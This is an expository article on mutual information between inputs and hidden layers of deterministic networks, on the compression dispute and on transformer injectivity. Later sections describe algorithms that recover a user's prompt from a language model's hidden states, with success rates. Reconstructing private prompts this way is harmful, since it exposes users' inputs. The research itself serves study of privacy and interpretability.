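# Mutual information between inputs and hidden layers in deterministic neural networks, and the dispute over measured compression

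## Mutual information, the data processing inequality and layers as functions of the input

A neural network is a sequence of simple functions called layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to each sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through a set of labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. After training, the weights are fixed and an ordinary network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same numbers at every layer.

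Mutual information, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed describing each hidden layer by its mutual information with the input and with the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted both quantities during the training of small networks and reported that information about the input rises briefly and then falls for most of training. They called this fall compression and took it to be a large part of why trained networks perform well on examples they were not trained on. Critics replied that in a deterministic network the exact mutual information between the input and a layer is usually constant for a finite dataset and infinite for continuous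 inputs, so they attributed the reported fall to the way the experimenters had measured it.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all values of X and the base-2 logarithm puts the result in bits. The term log₂ (1/p(x)) is large for improbable values, so entropy is average surprise. With n equally likely values it comes to log₂ n, the most that n values allow.

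Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. A binary code for reporting a long series of winners can use codewords ranging from one digit for the favourite to six for each of the four outsiders. This takes an average of 2 digits per race, compared with 3 if the horses were evenly matched. The entropy of the race is exactly 2 bits, and no code that can be decoded unambiguously has a shorter average length.

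Conditional entropy, H(X|T), is the uncertainty about X that remains when T is known. To compute it, take each value t in turn, find the entropy of X among the cases where T = t, and average the results with the probabilities of t as weights. It is zero exactly when T determines X. Mutual information is the difference that T makes:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

By the chain rule for entropy, H(X,T) = H(T) + H(X|T), the mutual information I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) equals H(X) + H(T) − H(X,T). Swapping X and T doesn't change this expression, so T carries as much information about X as X carries about T. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when X and T are independent.

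Let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so that H(X) = 2 bits. If T = 2X + 1, then T is 1, 3, 5 or 7, and each value comes from a single X, so H(X|T) = 0 and T contains both bits of information about X. If T instead indicates only whether X is at least 2, each value of T leaves two equally likely values of X, so H(X|T) = 1 bit and T contains one bit of information about X.

In both cases T is a function of X, and for functions there is a shortcut. By symmetry I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X). Knowing X settles T completely, so H(T|X) = 0 and

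I(X;T) = H(T).

The mutual information between a discrete input X and the output T of a deterministic layer equals the entropy of T. For a given input distribution, that entropy depends only on which inputs the layer maps to the same output. If X has n equally likely values and kⱼ of them map to the jth output, then H(T) = log₂ n − Σ (kⱼ/n) log₂ kⱼ, so an output reached from only one input subtracts nothing. For example, suppose X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a single unit with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, computes T = max(0, X − 1). The unit maps 0 and 1 to the same output and 2 and 3 to separate outputs, so T has 1.5 bits of information about X, out of the original 2.

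Mutual information does not depend on how far apart the outputs are. T = X/1,000 keeps 2 bits, and so does any scrambling of the four values, because both maps are injective, meaning they never send two different inputs to the same output. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw this invariance as an advantage because it lets one compare networks whose individual units encode quite different features. They also conceded a serious drawback, which is that randomly shuffling the input patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged, so it cannot on its own distinguish a simple rule from an extremely complicated one. To address this, they introduced noise by treating the output of a sigmoid unit (one with an S-shaped activation function) as a probability. This made the label rule random, so the distance to the decision boundary affected the mutual information.

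### The data processing inequality

Suppose T1 depends on X, and T2 depends on X only through T1. Information theorists write this as X → T1 → T2 and call it a Markov chain. Formally, given T1, the variables X and T2 are independent. The condition holds automatically when T2 is a function of T1, and it still holds when T2 is a function of T1 plus noise unrelated to X. The data processing inequality then says that

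I(X;T1) ≥ I(X;T2).

Processing T1 further, by whatever rule, cannot add information about X.

The proof, which Bédard gives in a few lines, asks how much T1 and T2 together reveal about X and splits the answer in two ways. It needs one more definition. The conditional mutual information I(X;T2|T1) = H(X|T1) − H(X|T1,T2) is what T2 adds for someone who already has T1. Start from

I(X;T1,T2) = H(X) − H(X|T1,T2).

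Subtracting and adding H(X|T1) on the right gives

I(X;T1,T2) = I(X;T1) + I(X;T2|T1),

while doing the same with H(X|T2) gives

I(X;T1,T2) = I(X;T2) + I(X;T1|T2).

In a Markov chain T2 has nothing to add once T1 is given, so I(X;T2|T1) = 0. Equating the two expansions leaves

I(X;T1) = I(X;T2) + I(X;T1|T2).

The term I(X;T1|T2) is an average of ordinary mutual informations, one for each value of T2, so it cannot be negative. The inequality follows.

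This last equation is more useful than the inequality because it gives the size of the loss. The step from T1 to T2 loses I(X;T1|T2), the information about X that T1 adds once T2 is known. The inequality becomes an equality when that term is zero, meaning that X → T2 → T1 is also a Markov chain. With T1 = 2X + 1 and T2 the answer to "is T1 at least 5?", the equation in bits is 2 = 1 + 1.

The equality I(X;T1) = I(X;T2) can hold even when T2 does not determine T1. For example, if T1 consists of X and an unrelated coin toss, and T2 keeps only X, then T2 loses the toss but no information about X. In a deterministic network with a discrete input, T1 is a function of X, so the loss I(X;T1|T2) reduces to H(T1|T2), and equality holds exactly when T1 can be recovered from T2. A layer therefore loses information about the input if and only if it maps distinct values of the previous layer to the same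 value.

### Layers as a Markov chain

Write T1, T2, …, TL for the layers of a feed-forward network, the last being the output. Each Tℓ is the whole vector of activations in its layer, and it counts as a random variable because the input is one. With the weights fixed, T1 is a function of X, T2 a function of T1, and so on. The label Y goes at the other end of the chain:

Y → X → T1 → T2 → … → TL.

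The arrow from Y to X means that a running network has access to the label only through the input, and it does not require that labels cause inputs. The labels did shape the weights during training, but the calculation takes the weights as given. The chain also assumes that each layer takes input only from the one before it. If a connection skips a layer, later layers can receive earlier information that did not pass through that layer, so one has to count the values the connection carries as part of that layer.

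Applying the data processing inequality along the chain yields two sequences, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, set side by side:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T1) ≥ I(X;T2) ≥ … ≥ I(X;TL)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T1;Y) ≥ I(T2;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(TL;Y)

The sequence for Y implies that if one layer loses information about the label, no later layer can recover it, as Tishby and Zaslavsky pointed out in 2015. A good classifier therefore needs every layer to keep I(T;Y) high, but I(X;T) only has to be at least as large as I(T;Y), because T depends on Y only through X.

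Both sequences concern true values. Researchers usually plot estimates, which need not obey them, as *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains. Suppose an experimenter groups activations into bins of width 0.5 before counting them. With X as above and T1 = X/10, all four activations land in one bin and the estimate is 0 bits. If the next layer, T2, multiplies by 10, its activations land in four different bins and the estimate rises to 2 bits. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the binned T2 cannot be computed from the binned T1 and so the binned versions do not form a Markov chain, even though the network computes T2 from T1.

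Geiger cites a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units in which the estimates violated the inequality. Throughout training, the estimate for the two-unit third layer stayed below the estimate for the twelve-unit fourth layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) summarises work on VGG16, a widely used image classifier, in which the estimates satisfied the inequality at all layers but one. Because the inequality is a theorem, such violations are evidence only about the estimator, not about the network.

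### Between layers and over time

The data processing inequality means that, at any given epoch (one pass through the training data), I(X;T) cannot increase from earlier layers to later ones. Claims of a compression phase concern changes within a single layer during training, where I(X;T) is said to be lower at, for example, epoch 1,000 than at epoch 100.

The data processing inequality does not support claims about how a layer's mutual information with the input X changes during training. The weights at epochs 100 and 1,000 define two different functions of X, and the network does not compute the later version of a layer from the earlier one. Between these epochs, mutual information with X might rise from 10 to 11 bits in one layer and from 8 to 9 bits in the next. The inequality would still hold at both epochs, because the deeper layer has less information about X than the layer before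 it.

The data processing inequality permits information loss between layers but does not require it. People tend to read it as requiring loss, which is partly why they easily confuse the two comparisons. Tishby and Zaslavsky wrote that each successive layer "also compresses its inputs", but this does not follow from the inequality. A hundred layers that each compute something like 2X + 1 would lose no information. The hidden layers of RevNets can be run backwards to recover the input, so equality holds from one reversible layer to the next. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) counts RevNets among the designs with state-of-the-art performance on new data.

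### The information bottleneck

Why would anyone want I(X;T) to be small? The idea is older than its use on deep networks. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, were after a definition of relevant information, and their leading example was speech. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it preserves the words. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable Y, here the words spoken, and a good summary T of the signal X keeps what bears on Y and drops the rest. They proposed choosing T, by a rule that may involve chance, so as to minimise

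I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The nonnegative number β sets how much weight relevance gets. At β = 0, the best summary maps every input to a single point. As β grows, the best summary keeps more detail.

To illustrate the objective with the four-valued X, let the label Y indicate whether X is at least 2, so that I(X;Y) = 1 bit. We can then compare four candidates for T.

| T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
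|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Is X at least 2? | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Is X odd? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For β above 1, no summary does better than the threshold question, because I(X;T) can never be less than I(T;Y). For β below 1, the constant is best. The copy 2X + 1 is always worse than the threshold question because it keeps an extra bit that is irrelevant to the label. A low I(X;T) does not by itself make a summary good, since the odd-or-even question is as compressed as the threshold question but useless for predicting Y.

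Statisticians would call the threshold answer a minimal sufficient statistic. It is sufficient because I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal because no sufficient summary has a smaller I(X;T). Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that every layer of a good network should approximate one. The 2017 report of a compression phase attracted so much attention because it suggested that standard training optimizes the bottleneck objective even though it contains no term that rewards a low I(X;T).

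Researchers hoped that compression would improve generalisation, meaning performance on new examples. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, explain the intuition that a compressed layer should discard the particulars of individual training examples, along with variations unrelated to the class, and so avoid overfitting. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued more formally that the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples has an upper bound proportional to K/√n, where K is the number of distinct values T can take, and they put the effective K at about 2 to the power I(X;T). They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation. That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because the bound only limits how large the error can be. A layer with a large K has a weaker guarantee but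 may still generalise well.

Later attempts to make the link rigorous ran into a further difficulty. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, discuss a conjecture from 2019 which says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a network's average error on new data and on its training data is at most

√[ (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n ].

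Under this formula, each additional bit in the layer roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. But the reasoning behind it assumes that the map from X to T is fixed before the training data is seen, and in practice training produces that map. In 2020, Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which I(X;T) is small but the map has overfitted. Kawaguchi and colleagues later proved a bound that depends on the sum of I(X;T|Y) and the mutual information between the training set and the learned map. I(X;T|Y) equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y) and is the part of the layer's information that has no bearing on the label (1 bit for the copy in the table, 0 for the threshold). They describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to limit generalisation error, but not a necessary one. Their main theorem assumes that inputs come from a finite set, so that the quantities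 in it are finite.

So there is a reasonable but limited case for caring whether I(X;T) is small. The objective, the bounds and the 2017 plots all treat it as a quantity that can vary with the weights. In a deterministic network with discrete inputs, it equals H(T), which is lower than H(X) only if the layer maps different inputs to exactly the same activation vector. What does I(X;T) equal in a trained network with real-valued activations and ordinary activation functions?

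## Finite data: the information in a layer is a constant

For a dataset of N distinct, equally likely inputs, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is log₂ N bits. With an activation function such as tanh, this value is the same in every layer and before, during and after training. The 2017 experiments used all 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits, so the constant is 12 bits.

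The information in a layer can be lower than this value only if different inputs produce exactly the same activation vector, so the main step in the derivation is to show how rare these collisions are.

### Why inputs almost never collide

Take the narrowest possible layer, a single unit. It computes T = f(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the input's components and b is a constant. Suppose f is strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises (or always falls). The function tanh is an example: it levels off towards −1 and 1 but never becomes completely flat. Such a function gives equal outputs only for equal arguments, so two inputs x and x′ collide only if w·x + b = w·x′ + b. The constant b cancels, which leaves

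w·(x − x′) = 0.

In other words, the weight vector must be orthogonal to the difference between the two inputs. The vectors that meet this condition form a line through the origin if there are two weights, and an eleven-dimensional subspace if there are twelve. Such a subspace has measure zero, meaning it has no volume, so weights drawn from a Gaussian or any other distribution with a density fall in it with probability zero.

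The four inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form six pairs, and the weights that fail to separate at least one pair lie on four lines: w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0, w₁ = w₂ and w₁ = −w₂. Any weight vector off those lines keeps all 2 bits. With 4,096 inputs there are 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs, and each rules out one slice of weight space. Each slice has zero volume, so finitely many of them together also have zero volume. A single unit with random weights therefore keeps all 4,096 inputs apart and retains all 12 bits.

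Collisions occur on the slices, and they can be severe. If all twelve weights equal 1, the weighted sum counts the ones in the pattern, so it takes only 13 values and the unit has about 2.8 bits of information about the input. But adding a random amount to each weight, however tiny, restores the information to 12 bits with probability one.

A wider layer is even less likely to merge two inputs, because the weight vectors of all its units would have to be orthogonal to the same difference. For a second layer, the argument repeats. If the first layer has kept the inputs apart, the second receives N distinct vectors, and one of its units can merge two of them only if its weights are orthogonal to the difference between those two vectors. Which weights are bad now depends on the first layer, but for every first layer without collisions they have measure zero, so they have measure zero overall.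 The same step works for the third layer and all later ones. Hence

I(X;T) = H(X) = log₂ N

at every layer, for all weights outside a set of measure zero.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) state this result for strictly monotone activations in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They explain that it holds even for narrow layers because a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of the activations. A single tanh unit has to fit 4,096 values between −1 and 1, so neighbouring values are on average less than 0.0005 apart. The size of these gaps does not affect the mutual information as long as the values are distinct.

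The label information is constant too. If T determines X, then T contains all the information X does about the label, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). With exact values, all layers therefore sit at the same point in the information plane (the plot of I(X;T) against I(T;Y)) before and throughout training.

The constant depends on the size of the dataset. For the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Adding another 10,000 distinct images would raise it by exactly 1 bit, even if the network stayed the same.

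### What the argument assumes

The derivation uses exact real numbers, but computers round, which can make activations identical if they are close enough together. It also uses strictly monotone activation functions, such as tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU (which replaces the flat half of ReLU with a gentle slope). ReLU itself is not strictly monotone.

The third assumption is less obvious. Random initial weights avoid the exceptional set with probability one, but trained weights are not random draws, and some training procedures put them on that set. Pruning, for example, sets selected weights to exactly zero. If it removes every weight attached to one of the twelve binary inputs, patterns that differ only in that input produce the same activations, and the network loses 1 bit of information.

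Each step of ordinary gradient descent replaces the weights θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) gives a condition under which such a step cannot move random weights onto a set of measure zero. The loss must be twice differentiable, and the matrix I − η∇²L(θ), which describes how the step stretches or shrinks the space around θ, must be invertible for almost every θ. The step may then shrink a region of weights, but it cannot reduce the region's volume to zero.

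The one-weight loss L = aθ²/2 shows what the condition excludes. A gradient step takes θ to (1 − ηa)θ. If η is exactly 1/a, every starting point reaches 0 in one step, and the argument fails if 0 is an exceptional value. For any other step size, different starting points stay different, and only 0 itself maps to 0. With a small step size, a nonzero weight approaches 0 but never reaches it, so the guarantee covers any finite number of steps but not the limit. Von Strauss also leaves out training that clips weights or gradients, projects the weights onto a constraint, or updates them in low precision.

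### ReLU and step functions

With ReLU, two inputs whose weighted sums are both negative have the same output, zero. A small change to the weights keeps both sums negative, so the outputs stay equal. The weights that give these inputs the same output therefore fill a region with positive volume, and randomly chosen weights can easily be in it.

How much does a whole layer lose? Consider two distinct inputs and look at the units one by one. A unit that is on (has a positive output) for one input and off for the other separates them. A unit that is on for both also separates them, unless its weights are orthogonal to their difference. So apart from a set of weights with measure zero, a ReLU layer merges two inputs only if every unit in the layer is off for both. All the inputs it merges go to the same place, the vector of zeros. If k of N inputs switch off the whole layer, then

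I(X;T) = log₂ N − (k/N) log₂ k.

If weights are equally likely to be positive or negative and there are no constant terms, a ReLU unit outputs zero for a given nonzero input half the time. All units in a layer of ten then output zero with probability 1/1,024, which is about 4 inputs out of 4,096. If exactly 4 inputs map to zero, the layer loses 0.002 bits. In a layer of two units, about 1,024 inputs map to zero, and the layer loses about 2.5 bits. A wide ReLU layer therefore keeps almost all the information about the input, while a narrow one can lose a noticeable amount, and that amount can change as training changes the weights.

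A step function, which outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, merges far more inputs. Each unit's output depends only on which side of a boundary the input is on, so a layer of m units has at most 2^m different outputs and carries at most m bits. A single step unit can carry at most 1 of the 12 bits, whatever its weights.

### A quantity with no slope

With ReLU or step functions, I(X;T) is therefore not the same constant for nearly all weights, but Amjad and Geiger showed that it is still piecewise constant. Changing the weights changes the activations, but the mutual information can change only when two data points that had different activations come to share one, or the reverse.

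One of their examples uses a small network with two ReLU units and a single output,

T = max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − a − b).

The output T is 0 up to x = a, rises linearly until x = a + b, and stays at b from there on. Let the input be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, and fix b at 0.1. At a = 0.35, only the input 0.4 falls on the slope. The input 0.2 maps to 0, while 0.6 and 0.8 both map to 0.1, so the mutual information between the input and T is 1.5 bits. When a reaches 0.4, the input 0.4 also maps to 0, and the mutual information drops to 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit until a passes 0.5, when 0.6 moves onto the slope and the value jumps back to 1.5 bits. Plotted against a, the mutual information is a series of flat stretches with jumps between them.

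I(X;T) is piecewise constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of I(T;Y), the other term in the bottleneck objective. Amjad and Geiger concluded that gradient-based methods cannot train a deterministic network to minimise this objective on a finite dataset. Standard training can still lower I(X;T) in a narrow ReLU layer as a side effect, if the weights cross a jump while moving for some other reason, but no gradient of I(X;T) makes them do so. With tanh, I(X;T) is constant over almost the whole space of weights and changes only on the exceptional slices.

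### The exact value during training

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, rebuilt the 2017 network, which has twelve inputs followed by layers of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and trained it to sort the 4,096 patterns into two classes. The usual estimate of I(X;T) in this network sorts each activation into one of 30 intervals. Saxe and colleagues also computed I(X;T) at full machine precision, treating two activations as equal only when the computer stored them as the same number. In single precision, this amounts to roughly 2³² intervals per unit.

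At that resolution, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training in both a tanh network and a ReLU network. It fell only in the last and smallest layers, near the very end of training. The tanh units there had moved so close to −1 and 1 that some different activations were rounded to the same stored number. The stored numbers did lose information, but the loss came from rounding, which the derivation leaves out.

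Goldfeld and colleagues estimated I(X;T) for the 2017 model with smaller and smaller intervals, and the curves converged to the same limit of 12 bits. The orthogonality argument does not guarantee that training will avoid the exceptional set of weights, but the plots are evidence that it did in these runs.

### Language models

Language models also have discrete inputs. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and prompts have a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which compute a vector, the hidden state, for each position in the prompt at each layer, using only the tokens up to that position. Only the hidden state at the last position can therefore depend on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it.

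There are good reasons to expect collisions here. Attention, the operation that passes information between positions, takes weighted averages, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. Normalisation steps rescale each vector and discard its original length. Many models use the activation function GELU, which is not monotone because it dips below zero before it rises. The orthogonality argument doesn't cover these operations.

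*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that different prompts nevertheless have different last-position hidden states with probability one. The proof uses real-analyticity instead of monotonicity. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Tanh, GELU, attention and the usual normalisation are all real-analytic, and so is any finite combination of them. For two prompts s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final hidden states when the model has weights θ. Then h is real-analytic in θ, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. This rule can fail for functions that aren't analytic, such as ReLU, which is zero on half the line and positive on the other half.

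To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, one can switch off the rest of the network so that the final state contains only the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy the first differing token into the final state. So each pair of prompts collides only on a set of weights with measure zero. Since there are finitely many pairs, the union of these sets also has measure zero.

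For training, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the standard loss meets the invertibility condition for almost all weights, so it never carries randomly initialised weights onto the collision set. The theorem requires:

- a decoder-only transformer with real-analytic components and at least one attention head in each block
- a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length
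- initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density
- a finite number of gradient steps, on single examples, batches or the full dataset, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The analyticity requirement is mild in practice. All 18 models surveyed, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use analytic activation functions. Someone could still deliberately create a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

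The theorem concerns the final hidden state. Von Strauss extended the analysis to each layer separately and found that a layer either merges some pair of prompts for every choice of weights or merges none for almost every choice. The initial token vectors, before any attention, are of the first kind because the vector at the last position does not depend on earlier tokens. For a layer of the second kind, I(X;T) equals H(X) for almost every choice of weights, which is 16.6 bits for 100,000 distinct and equally likely prompts.

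### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the prediction on 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection. They compared the last-position states of about 5 billion pairs of prompts, counting states less than 0.000001 apart as a collision, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with each token in the vocabulary in turn. For Gemma 3-1B this produced more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

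No such search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. The tests therefore support the theorem but could not replace it. They are more useful for showing how far apart the states are, which the theorem does not specify.

In another experiment, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, so a compressed summary that kept only what the prediction needs would drop the passage. The final hidden states stayed distinct in all three models tested. The smallest distance between them was 3.5 in Mistral-7B and 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

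Nikolaou and colleagues present their work as a challenge to the view that networks learn by compressing their inputs. Their theorem rules out a fall in the exact I(X;T) under its conditions. But it also holds for an untrained transformer with random weights, so we can't infer from the preserved information how training works or whether it involves compression in some looser sense.

Rounding the hidden states can create collisions. Von Strauss drew prompts from 100,000 texts, ran them through Llama and Qwen models, and found no two identical states at the models' normal precision. Rounding each activation to 8 bits afterwards also produced no collisions. At 4 bits, which allows at most 16 values per activation, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the weights instead still lets the activations take many values, and Nikolaou and colleagues found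 no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and tracked how close its most similar prompts were, relative to the average length of a hidden state. The figure stayed near 0.2 throughout, with no trend towards collision.

### Recovering the prompt

If each prompt has its own hidden state, the state determines the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search at each later position. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, but in the worst case it checks the whole vocabulary once per position.

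On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took over an hour per prompt. With Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the algorithm tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per token on average.

According to the theorem, the final hidden state alone determines the prompt, but the SIPIT algorithm uses the states at all positions to recover one token at a time. With only the final state, one could in principle run every possible prompt through the model and look for one that produces the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

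Even with all the states available, success depends on the search. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked GPT-2 Small with a different procedure. For each position they start from an arbitrary vector in place of the token and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's hidden state approaches the target. Only then do they look up the nearest real tokens and check whether one of them reproduces the state. They tried three settings on ten-token prompts taken from web pages:

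| Gradient steps per token | Candidates checked | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

On 100 of these prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the new procedure recovered 96% at the setting that used the most compute. When Słowikowski and Majewski held the number of candidates at 2,000 and increased the number of steps from 250 to 2,000, the share of prompts recovered rose from about 14% to 84%. The hidden states contained the same information about the prompts in every run, because the exact I(X;T) equals the entropy of the prompts no matter how many of them a search recovers.

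The failures were concentrated in the most common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. GPT-2 represents many frequent words by vectors that lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. The procedure rarely missed names, technical terms and digits, whose vectors are farther from their neighbours. When every token was right, the recovered prompt reproduced the hidden states almost perfectly, but a single wrong token made the error about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. An attacker can therefore tell that a recovery has failed without seeing the original text.

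## Continuous inputs: the information in a layer is infinite

The value log₂ N comes from treating the N examples in a dataset as the only possible inputs. To make a claim about all handwritten digits, including those outside the dataset, researchers usually model the input as a vector of real numbers with a continuous distribution. The mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is then infinite for tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU networks of any width, for almost every choice of weights. This was known before the dispute began, and Saxe and colleagues credit the observation to earlier work, including a 1981 paper by Laughlin and the 2015 paper by Tishby and Zaslavsky.

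### Mutual information from partitions

The formula I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) often fails for a continuous X, because both entropies can be infinite and ∞ − ∞ has no definite value. The general definition avoids the problem by going through discrete variables. Cut the range of X into finitely many cells, do the same for T, and record only the cells in which X and T fall. The two cell labels are discrete, so they have an ordinary mutual information. I(X;T) is the supremum of these values, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds:

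I(X;T) = sup I([X]_P; [T]_Q),

where P and Q run over all finite partitions and [X]_P is the cell of P that contains X. By the data processing inequality, splitting a cell can never lower the value. If X and T have finitely many values, the best partition puts each value in its own cell, and the definition agrees with the earlier one.

Let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let T = X. If we divide the interval into 2^k equal cells, X is equally likely to fall in any of them, and T always falls in the same cell as X. The mutual information between their cells is therefore k bits, which correspond to the first k binary digits of X. Since k can be any whole number, the mutual information between X and T, which is the supremum over all finite partitions, is infinite.

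*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses the same construction for other functions. Suppose that T falls in some region with probability δ and has a continuous distribution there. Divide the region into n cells of equal probability and treat everything outside it as one more cell. For X, use the sets of inputs that the network maps to each of these cells. The mutual information between the cells is then

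δ log₂(n/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)),

which grows without limit as n increases, however small δ is. If only 1% of the distribution is continuous, each additional bit takes 2^100 times as many cells, but the supremum is still infinite.

### The trap in differential entropy

For continuous variables, mutual information is often easier to compute from

I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X),

where h is differential entropy. Its definition replaces the probabilities in ordinary entropy with a density p and the sum with an integral:

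h(T) = ∫ p(t) log₂(1/p(t)) dt.

A variable that is uniform on an interval of length a has density 1/a, so its differential entropy is log₂ a, which is 3 bits for length 8, 0 for length 1 and −3 bits for length 1/8. If we divide the range of T into cells of width Δ, the ordinary entropy of the cell containing T is about h(T) + log₂(1/Δ). Differential entropy can be negative because it omits the log₂(1/Δ) term, which goes to infinity as the cells shrink. The omitted terms cancel in the difference h(T) − h(T|X), provided that both differential entropies are finite.

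In a deterministic layer, h(T|X) is −∞, whereas H(T|X) is 0 when the variables are discrete. Knowing X fixes T at a single point. If the range of T is divided into cells of width Δ, that point falls in one cell however small Δ is, so the ordinary entropy of the cell is 0. The differential entropy is therefore about log₂ Δ, which goes to −∞ as Δ shrinks. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) uses a binning argument of this kind to show that the mutual information is infinite. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) draws the same conclusion for network layers, because h(T) − h(T|X) is infinite if h(T) is finite and h(T|X) is −∞.

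Mistakenly setting h(T|X) to zero gives I(X;T) = h(T). For T = wX with X uniform on [0, 1], this equals log₂ w. The mistake is visible at w = 1/2, where the result is −1 bit, because mutual information cannot be negative. At w = 8 the result is a plausible 3 bits. If the weight grew during training, a plot of h(T) would rise even though the mutual information was infinite at every epoch.

### What a little noise does

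Adding noise to T makes the mutual information finite and shows how the infinity arises. Let X be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let

T = wX + Z,

where the noise Z is normal with standard deviation s and independent of X. A normal variable with variance v has differential entropy ½ log₂(2πev). The variance of T is w² + s², and once X is known only the noise variance s² remains. Subtracting the two entropies gives

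I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/s²).

| Noise s | Bits at w = 1 | Bits at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

Once the noise is small compared with w, each tenfold reduction in s adds about 3.3 bits, without limit. An ordinary network has s = 0, so the information is infinite, and any finite figure obtained by adding noise reflects the choice of s. Figures obtained by binning likewise reflect the choice of bin width, and Geiger notes that the standard deviation of the noise plays much the same role as the width of the bins.

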